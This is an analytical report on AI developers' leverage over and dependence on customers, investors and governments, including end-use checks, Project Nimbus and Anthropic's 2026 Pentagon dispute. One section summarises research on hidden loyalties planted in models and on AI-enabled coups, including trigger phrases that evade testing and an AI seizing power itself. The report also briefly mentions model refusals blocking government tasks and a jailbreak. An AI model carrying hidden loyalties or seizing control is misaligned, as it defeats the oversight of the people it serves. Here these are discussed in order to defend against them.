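Amazon also has leverage over Anthropic through $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans. According to Zinner, when the loans mature, Amazon can choose to recover the money by keeping payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Anthropic would then receive less cash from its business with Amazon, possibly when it needed the money.

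Sellers of expensive equipment have long lent money to their buyers, and the practice is not sinister in itself. The developer gets chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, and the supplier shares the risk that the revenue never comes. Broadcom has taken on a lot of that risk. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic, and has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could be left with unpaid notes and the leasing company's debts.

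### Rival backers and mutual dependence

A developer with several backers can play them off against each other. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and, according to its filing, manages them as "a single, fungible pool". It also sells Claude on all three major clouds. If Amazon made an unreasonable demand, Anthropic could at least move some of its work and sales to Google. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, although it would still need a chip supplier (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

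Having several backers protects Anthropic well against demands that only one of them would make, such as a launch exclusive to Amazon's cloud, but less well against demands they all share. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so each gains if Anthropic grows faster. Anthropic therefore can't escape pressure for quicker releases by switching between them.

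Anthropic's suppliers also depend on it, some much more than others. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to each supplier with that supplier's revenue. The commitments equal 63% of revenue at SpaceX and 39% at both Broadcom and Akamai, a cloud company. At Nscale, a young data-centre firm, they are about 23 times revenue. They equal only 4.1% of revenue at Alphabet, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon.

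SpaceX would lose a great deal by giving Anthropic 90 days' notice, so its right to do so is less of a threat. Nscale has little power to make demands, though a developer should worry about whether such a small supplier can deliver. The three biggest cloud providers could lose Anthropic's business with little damage to their revenue.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a strong reason not to cut off Anthropic's chips. Amazon valued the stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September. If a dispute cut that value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments. But the stake also gives Amazon a reason to oppose a delay or a safety commitment that would lower the share price, and it can press that view without threatening to leave.

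## Checking what a large customer wants built and how it will use it

A developer that has measured its dependence on a customer still has to find out whether it has a reason to refuse the customer's business. It should do this before its salespeople promise anything, because a customer that has already made plans assuming the developer will agree is harder to turn down.

Suppose a state-owned phone company with 20 million subscribers offers a developer $100 million a year for a model that will answer customer-service questions.

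### From the declaration to the decision

The developer starts by asking for a written declaration of end use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes one for companies that buy AI chips. The buyer would state its line of business, what work it plans to run and in which regions, and would acknowledge the prohibited uses. A developer selling access to a model could ask for the same information, and also ask who will see the outputs.

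The phone company declares 5 million support conversations a month. At about 3,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), those conversations would use about 15 billion tokens a month.

The developer then compares the declaration with the customer's real business. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using registry filings, annual reports and financial statements. They would rather have independent auditors with local knowledge make the comparison, since a customer can falsify the documents it provides.

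The size of the order is also worth checking. The phone company wants enough capacity for 600 billion tokens a month, 40 times what it declared. It may just be planning for growth, but 600 billion tokens is also exactly what it would need to read a transcript of every call on its network, if each of its 20 million subscribers makes 60 calls a month and each transcript takes 500 tokens.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such comparisons as low, because a moderately well-funded adversary could set up or buy a front company whose business would explain the order. The rating is their own untested judgement, and it concerns chips, which the seller rarely sees again. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can learn more if it wants to. BIS warns exporters against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about end use.

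The developer next asks who could be harmed. These people usually have no part in the deal. In this case, they are the subscribers and everyone they call.

In its 2020 guidance on selling surveillance products to foreign governments, the US State Department asks sellers to consider how a buyer could misuse the product, the human-rights record of the agency buying it, and whether the country's laws protect the people affected. It also tells them to look at resellers and other intermediaries. The OECD's general approach to due diligence continues after the sale, when companies should track whether their precautions work, report on them, and help repair harm they have contributed to.

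Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives four minimum tests for surveillance technology: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Google developed them with Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human-rights consultancy. Reading every call might be legal in the phone company's country, but it would fail the necessity test because answering questions about bills doesn't require it.

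Some requests deserve a closer look whatever the declared use:

| Request | Ordinary reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A custom model | The customer has specialised documents or vocabulary | The developer can't inspect the training data |
| Loosened safeguards | A security firm needs to analyse malicious code | The exemption covers the whole account, not one task |
| Exclusive access | The customer wants to protect its own data | Nobody else can get the same capability |
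| Less monitoring | The work is confidential | Nobody outside the customer's team could notice misuse |

The phone company asks for a custom model that labels calls by topic, including politics, and wants the developer to keep no logs.

The developer can now approve the deal, approve it with conditions, or refuse. For example, it could agree to the customer service work, cap usage at about 15 billion tokens, and decline to build the call-labelling model. If the phone company then loses interest in customer service, the developer has learned that this wasn't the company's main reason for wanting the deal.

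### Google's review of cloud deals

Google's AI Principles, published in June 2018, listed four kinds of AI it would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Within six months, Google had completed more than 100 reviews of "projects, products and deals", according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. 9to5Google describes a review group of senior experts, with a council of senior executives above it for the hardest cases. Early on, the reviews led Google to put a general-purpose facial-recognition service on hold.

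*Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020) describes two reviews that Google's cloud unit, where Frey was then a director, had of its own. One covered new products. The other covered deals in which Google would build custom AI for a client, and it took place well before signing. The committee included technical and non-technical staff, from people early in their careers to senior executives.

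Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, describes how reviewers worked across the company. They identified which principles applied to a project, weighed its likely benefits and harms, and consulted specialists in fields such as privacy. They then decided whether the project should go ahead, and could ask for tests or changes. Each decision could become a precedent for later ones.

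In September 2020 the cloud unit looked into using AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. It turned the project down after weeks of discussion because the system could perpetuate biases about race and gender, according to a news report that White reposted. Lending is legal and the client was apparently an ordinary business, so a check only for criminals or sanctioned owners would have approved the project.

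Google reported "hundreds" of reviews in 2022, and its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500, over twice the previous year's number. Most of the 2023 reviews were about putting generative models into Google's own products and features. The total doesn't separate out customer deals, so it doesn't show how many customers Google refused.

Frey rejected ethics checklists because the technology, the data and the use differ in every case. That is reasonable, but without a checklist it is harder for outsiders to judge whether Google's decisions were consistent, especially as Google kept many of them private.

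The scope of the deal review may have been a bigger weakness. Google had already reviewed its standard products, so the deal review concentrated on unusual and custom uses. The phone company could avoid this review by buying a standard transcription service and a standard language model and connecting the two itself. General-purpose models have made this easier because customers now need much less custom work.

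Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Reviewers had used the 2022 tests to apply the surveillance ban. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a review system that mainly covers launches. A forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and other reviews cover applications. The report describes no forum for customer contracts. The cloud unit may still review deals, but a launch review can't replace that work, because launch reviewers consider whether a product is safe to release in general, not what one customer plans to do with it.

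### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft staff must refer a project for Sensitive Uses review if it could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Because these triggers are based on possible harm, they can apply to a standard product used in a dangerous setting, which a review limited to custom work might miss.

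The best-documented case is Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice, software that imitates a real person's voice. A panel of specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering eventually approved its full release in February 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2021). Microsoft had to verify that the person whose voice a customer wanted to copy had consented, and a team that included staff trained in the company's AI policy had to approve each purchase.

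The same report says that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client wanted IBM to customise facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI board declined after concluding that manual checks would be enough.

Microsoft has also refused customers. Its president, Brad Smith, said in April 2019 that it had turned down a Californian police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. It had also declined to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the research group Freedom House rated as not free. But it had agreed to supply an American prison, where it judged that the use would be limited and would improve safety. All three customers wanted much the same technology, so Microsoft based its decisions on how and where it would be used.

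Microsoft later said publicly that it had declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. This claim is hard to test because it is so general. Smith's examples are better evidence, even though he didn't name the customers.

The programme was still running in 2025 under a wider name, the "Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies program". Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has a section on it among the pages on how Microsoft decides to release AI systems. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) announced a rebuilt internal standard. Some of its requirements always apply, and others depend on the scenario and on whether Microsoft is developing or deploying the system. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central check before release.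 Microsoft's emphasis, like Google's, seems to have moved towards checking releases, though scenario-specific rules could still cover a particular customer's plans.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google had assessed the deal in a confidential report about three months earlier. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes that report and a second one written after Google won.

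Google's staff warned that Israel might use the company's cloud in ways that helped violate human rights, including in the West Bank. They recommended getting further assurances before going ahead with the deal. BSR, which Google had hired to vet it, advised withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military.

The reports also set out what Google expected the contract to allow:

| What an end-use check needs | What Google expected |
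|---|---|
| To see how the customer uses the service | "Very limited visibility" |
| To keep risky work off the service | No right to restrict what the government moved to the cloud, including the Defence Ministry and the Israeli Security Agency |
| To enforce its own rules | Customers could use the service for anything lawful for them, and conflicting terms would favour the customer |
| To leave | Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with little chance for Google to walk away |
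| To cooperate with foreign investigators | A duty to tell Israel about requests for data and to resist them |

Google does seem to have kept some power to act. *Internal Google documents reveal concerns about its cloud contract with Israel*, an account of a *New York Times* story about some of the same documents, mentions a right to suspend customers who break Google's terms of service or acceptable use policy. But the contract reportedly didn't reflect the advisers' recommendations. In 2021, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry was asked whether Google could ever cut off the government and said that under the tender it could not.

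Both accounts could be partly right if Google could suspend one user but not end the service. But a company that can't see what its customer is doing can make little use of a right to suspend. Google's staff also thought the acceptable use policy was aimed mainly at material such as illegal content and computer viruses, which a government was unlikely to post.

Google answered The Intercept by repeating an old statement that it had been "very clear" about the contract's purpose and governing policies. It has long said that Nimbus is not meant for "highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" related to weapons or intelligence. According to the internal documents, Nimbus would carry unclassified work for the Defence Ministry and the security agency, and a separate contract would cover classified work. So Google's statement can be literally true even though the military is a customer.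 EFF, a digital-rights group, accuses Google and Amazon of choosing to look the other way.

The documents are strong evidence of what Google knew before it signed, but they don't show what the Israeli military then did with the service. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google's full set of AI tools was available to Israeli state customers, including the Defence Ministry, which BSR had advised against.

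Google could have afforded to refuse, so financial dependence doesn't explain its decision. It expected $3.3 billion from its Israeli data centre between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and private companies. That is about $660 million a year, or roughly 3.4% of the $19 billion that Google Cloud took in during 2021.

The tender's terms are a better explanation. The buyer had written them, and they ruled out most of the conditions that Google's advisers wanted. Google could either approve the deal largely as it stood or not bid. Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, was to approve the bid personally, informed of the risks.

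A developer bidding for a large contract should find out early which conditions the buyer will accept. If it can neither see nor restrict how the customer uses its product, it should judge the deal as though the worst plausible use will happen. A supplier can sometimes act after signing. Microsoft, which was not part of the Israeli government's Nimbus cloud contract, withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit.

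León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer The Intercept consulted, argued that Google could not meet the UN's voluntary principles on business and human rights if it could not keep checking how Israel used its products. Alphabet's board nevertheless cited those principles, along with Google's own AI Principles, when it opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of such checks.

### Identity checks and tiered access

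Some models can do things so dangerous that closing a customer's account after the first misuse would be too late. Helping to make a biological weapon is the usual example. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing power, so monitoring only the biggest orders could miss them.

Developers can instead decide in advance who may use which capabilities. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers:

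| Tier | Who gets access | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | None required |
| Exploration | Registered users, with identity checks as capability rises | Use recorded |
| Frontier | Vetted organisations with approved purposes | Identity and activity logged; access can be withdrawn |

They would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest score sets the tier. Suppose a nursing college wants an AI agent for teaching, a use that by itself would put the agent in tier 1. If the agent is moderately capable (tier 2) but can run laboratory equipment for days without supervision (tier 3), the college needs tier 3 access even though its purpose is harmless.

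Toh and Jain want regulators to run this system, but developers already do some of it themselves. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface.

Identity checks are less useful with large customers, because their identities are already well known. The risk is more likely to come from one of the thousands of employees and contractors who share the company's access. A developer should therefore approve named users for specific tasks, since a bank's security team might need a model that finds weaknesses in software but its marketing department does not. The developer should also have the customer tell it when approved users leave.

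Strict tiers can also shut out legitimate users. A small hospital defending its network may need the same hacking skills as the criminals attacking it, but it won't have access to them if developers vet only big companies to save money.

### Exclusive access and hidden loyalties

Another problem with tiers is that they give a few organisations capabilities that everyone else lacks. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use this kind of advantage to seize power.

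Leaders who want to take over a country have always needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do those people's jobs. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could lead to a coup:

- A head of state or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader.
- The head of an AI project builds in a hidden loyalty, so that a system appears to serve its official users but secretly serves someone else. Military robots might pass every security test and later join a coup.
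- Senior officials or insiders get exclusive access to the best AI for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

Most of the plotters in these scenarios run governments or AI projects. A large customer could also be a plotter if it is a government or has an ally inside the developer. The developer might notice the plot at the fourth step of the end-use check, since the plotter would probably ask for a custom model, exclusive access or less monitoring.

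Testing the finished model may not reveal a hidden loyalty. Suppose a custom model misbehaves on only one input in a million. If the developer tries 100,000 inputs at random, it has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. It would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a secret phrase, random testing might never produce it. The developer is better off inspecting the training data and recording who changed the model, so it has good reason to turn down a customer that wants to keep the data or those names secret.

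Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

A sales contract's rule against misuse might require a ministry's model to follow the ministry's lawful procedures even when the minister orders otherwise. The same rules would need to bind the developer's own executives, because a model could just as easily have a hidden loyalty to them.

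The proposal to share the strongest systems conflicts with tiered access. The more organisations have a dangerous capability, the more likely one of them is to misuse or lose it, but if only one organisation has it, nobody else can resist that organisation. A developer could compromise by giving top-tier access to a few organisations that don't answer to the same person and letting an outside body see who has it. For example, if the army gets a powerful planning model, the legislature's auditors could get it too.

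The argument is open to doubt because it rests on predictions about future AI, not on any documented request from a customer. A coup would also require a military to hand over a lot of control to AI before anyone objected, and armed forces tend to adopt new equipment slowly. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter doubted that the plotters would stay in charge. They would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and would have few people to control it, so it might take power for itself. If so, the plotters would be less likely to succeed, but the attempt would be even more dangerous for everyone else.

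Most requests for exclusivity have ordinary commercial reasons. A drug company that pays to train a model on its own research doesn't want competitors to use that model, and the developer can normally agree to keep it from them. The developer should be much more reluctant to promise one customer sole use of a new general-purpose model, even for six months. A customer doesn't need that promise just to protect its own data.

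## Government customers that can also regulate or punish the developer

An ordinary customer can do little worse to a developer than stop paying. A government customer can also write the rules the developer works under, prosecute its executives, tell other companies not to do business with it, and perhaps own part of it. Officials can use any of these powers if the developer refuses a demand, so a refusal could harm the developer more than losing the contract would.

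The hypothetical hospital chain in the first section could cost the developer $2 billion a year by leaving. A government that paid the developer only $200 million could cause the same loss by forbidding the hospital chain to use the developer's models.

Something close to this happened in 2026 between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War.

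### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts and most of those below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided the first of two lawsuits over the dispute.

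Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for the military. By January 2026, the version that applied to the Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits. Once it hands over a finished model, it can't see the Department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Software on the military's side scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. It therefore had to trust the Department to keep its word, much as Google had to trust Israel under Project Nimbus.

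### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Department contract for AI services.

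Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it kept the limit on surveillance because lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, and the limit on autonomous weapons because Claude wasn't reliable enough to run them. More reliable models could remove the second reason but not the first.

Suppose an agency lawfully holds location records, photographs and public posts for 10 million people. If an analyst needs an hour to combine one person's records into a profile, 100 analysts working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to profile everyone. A model might finish in days. If every step is legal, a contract clause allowing all lawful uses permits the whole project, even though no legislature had to consider it.

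Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

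The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the Department needs it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

### The label and how far it spread

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

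The formal letters cited two laws and, according to the law firm Jones Walker, bore the same date. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it didn't receive the written determination under one of the laws until March 19.

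Agencies with no part in the military contract stopped working with Anthropic within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from its website, a few months before Anthropic would need the commission to review its filings to go public.

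More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the label. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in total revenue in 2026. The military agreement could pay at most $200 million.

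Anthropic made that estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. Nobody can check it now, because Lin blocked the measures on March 26, after four weeks.

Hegseth's order to contractors could have harmed Anthropic more than the lost sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military. Read literally, the order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which rents most of its computing power from other companies. Measuring Anthropic's dependence on the government only by the government's own payments, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, would have missed this risk.

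### How Anthropic's investors divided

Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's position but regretted seeing national-security matters argued in public, and said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company.

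Others backed Anthropic. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company overall and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Claude had just become the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores, which gave some support to Hable's expectation. The Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation joined a group of investors and businesses that supported Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

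Six people out of about 270 investors is a small sample, and the largest investors matter far more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up, according to a Semafor report that Mathews cites. Jassy also met Amodei. Two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution.

Amazon had both a multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic and its own business with the government to protect. A government can therefore put pressure on a developer through the developer's investors, even if those investors don't object to the developer's policy. A developer should find out how much each of its large investors sells to the governments that are also the developer's customers.

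Anthropic kept both limits, so whatever its investors said in private didn't change the outcome. It was in a good position to resist because it had raised $30 billion weeks earlier and most of its biggest investors' shares carried no votes. A developer with six months of cash might have decided differently.

### The government's argument

The Department's basic argument is that an armed force shouldn't depend on a supplier that can limit its operations. Voters can remove a president, but not the executives of a software company. If each supplier adds its own moral limits, a commander has to remember which ones apply to each weapon or program.

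The problem is worse when decisions are urgent. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Suppose drones attack a ship at night, and the crew wants an AI system to choose which ones to shoot down because no person could do it fast enough. The drones could hit the ship before anyone answers the call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a wider role in operations, but even this narrow role is a bad arrangement for a navy.

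The Department also worried about what was inside the model. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Testing can't rule out a similar refusal in battle. The Associated Press (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao made the same point when the second case was argued, calling the model "a fundamental black box".

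This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Department was free to do, but a weaker one for the label. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, so opacity alone would count against every supplier. It also doesn't explain why a company that makes lorries for the army should stop using Claude to write its marketing.

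### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, on all but one of its main claims. Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth used two laws, and all challenges under one of them must go straight to the appeals court.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
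|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A procurement provision from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Other measures under review | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
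| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Warning to Anthropic | It should have come first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Label and most related measures unlawful | Label upheld, 2–1 |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The older law concerns an adversary, and Lin didn't think an American company that openly states its terms could be one. The 2018 law covers any person. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Motive doesn't matter under that reading, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the label could rest on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

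Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain danger once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary licence terms could now count as supply chain risks. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

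The majority's reading is possible but fits poorly with the rest of the definition. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe things a supplier hides from its customer, whereas Anthropic had put its two limits in the contract, where the customer could see them.

The judges also emphasised different but compatible facts. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't access a model once the military has it, and that the two limits existed only on paper. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains other restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. They also disagreed about the importance of an incident in which, by the Department's account, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Katsas thought it left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin noted that before the Department imposed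 the label, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection.

Both courts were examining the same officials' conduct in the same week, so different statutes can't explain their disagreement about free speech. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted even if Anthropic had kept quiet. It couldn't, partly because Michael had written in a memo that the risk rose when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The appeals court deferred more to the Department on national security and found that it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin seems to have the better evidence on motive, since Michael explicitly gave public criticism as a reason in the memo.

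Anthropic won the free-speech part of Lin's ruling because it had spoken publicly about its limits. Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. A developer that quietly refused the same clause might therefore have no free-speech claim. It would then have to rely on Lin's other grounds, which were that the government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, broke the procurement law and had no reasonable basis for the label.

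For now, the wider bans are blocked but the label under the 2018 law stands, so Anthropic can't supply Claude for the Department's work, either directly or through a contractor. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely, which lawyers at Blank Rome suggest they consider, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Such caution is understandable for a firm that depends on military contracts, but it means Anthropic can lose business because of the label even where no court has allowed the government to forbid that business.

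On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the Associated Press reported that the government was expected to fight her August ruling as well.

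### What OpenAI and Google can rely on

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. Hegseth's January order applies to any AI contract the Department signs, so OpenAI, Google and every other supplier face the same demand for an "any lawful use" clause. A supplier that accepts the clause has no contractual limit stricter than the law, but it can still rely on the law and on technical safeguards, meaning refusals trained into the model or filters around it.

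OpenAI and the Department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which The Information published and Lin described in her ruling. His opinion isn't strong evidence, because he had just lost the Pentagon's business and was writing about the rival that had gained some. But developers should ask what such a layer would do if the customer objected to it.

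| Where the limit is | Example | Who interprets it first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | Anthropic's two limits | Both sides | The developer may not see a breach |
| The law | "Any lawful use" | The government's own lawyers | It may not cover what AI has made possible |
| The technology | OpenAI's reported safety layer | The developer | The customer may call a refusal a malfunction |

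The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes relying on technical safeguards riskier. Judge Katsas counted Claude's built-in restrictions, and the tasks they had stopped, as evidence for the label. If motive doesn't matter, a safety layer that blocked a lawful military request could also count as "denying" the use of a product. OpenAI's contract may permit its safety layer, which would help. Still, a developer that gives up a contractual limit because it expects its filters to block the same uses could lose both protections.

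Google had already dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance, so an "any lawful use" clause conflicts with fewer of its published promises. That makes a dispute like Anthropic's less likely, but it also leaves Google with fewer published commitments to cite if it ever wants to refuse a request. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, which suggests that some staff at both companies would like firmer limits.

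Anthropic would have had a stronger position if its competitors had insisted on the same limits, because the Department could not have avoided them by switching vendors. Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows that he understood this. But competitors that agree with each other on terms for a customer risk breaking competition law, and a military that can't buy what it wants might compel developers to provide it.

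### When the government restricts models

In 2026, Anthropic faced export controls as well as the military label. On June 12, the Commerce Department used them to bar every foreign national, including some of Anthropic's own employees, from the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling the models for all its customers, so Americans lost access too.

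The administration blamed a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that it had learned about from Amazon. According to *AI #173*, a commentator's newsletter, officials complained that Amodei tried to explain why a shutdown was unnecessary instead of ordering one. The government later lifted the controls, and the models were available again by July 1.

Some critics suspect that the Pentagon dispute lay behind the order. *American government takes down Claude Fable* acknowledges that the evidence doesn't settle this. The government had a safety reason, and regulators need to be able to act against companies they have quarrelled with. But a developer in a dispute with one department can't know whether an order from another is connected. Krikorian's main complaint was that no rules existed for turning off a model like this. Without them, it is even harder to tell whether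 the order was motivated by safety or by the dispute.

A short shutdown can cost a developer more than a government contract is worth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. If a tenth of that came from the restricted models, and customers didn't switch to Anthropic's other models, the company would lose $200 million in 11 days.

Developers also give the government early access to new models. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. By April the National Security Agency, part of the same Department that had labelled Anthropic a risk, had reportedly begun using it. Submitting new models for government review is voluntary (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). But it is hard to refuse early access to a government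 that can shut the model off, and this gives officials the same kind of soft leverage as a fund that might invest again.

### When the government might own shares

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report cited by PYMNTS. A source told Reuters that the White House and Anthropic had held no such talks. President Trump has said he was considering ways to offer the public a stake in leading AI companies.

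A 5% government stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the roughly $852 billion valuation implied by its 2026 funding round. The case for a stake is that the public would share in the profits of a technology that could disrupt many people's work. It might also protect the developer, because the government would lose about $8.5 billion on its shares if an order like the one in June cut OpenAI's value by a fifth.

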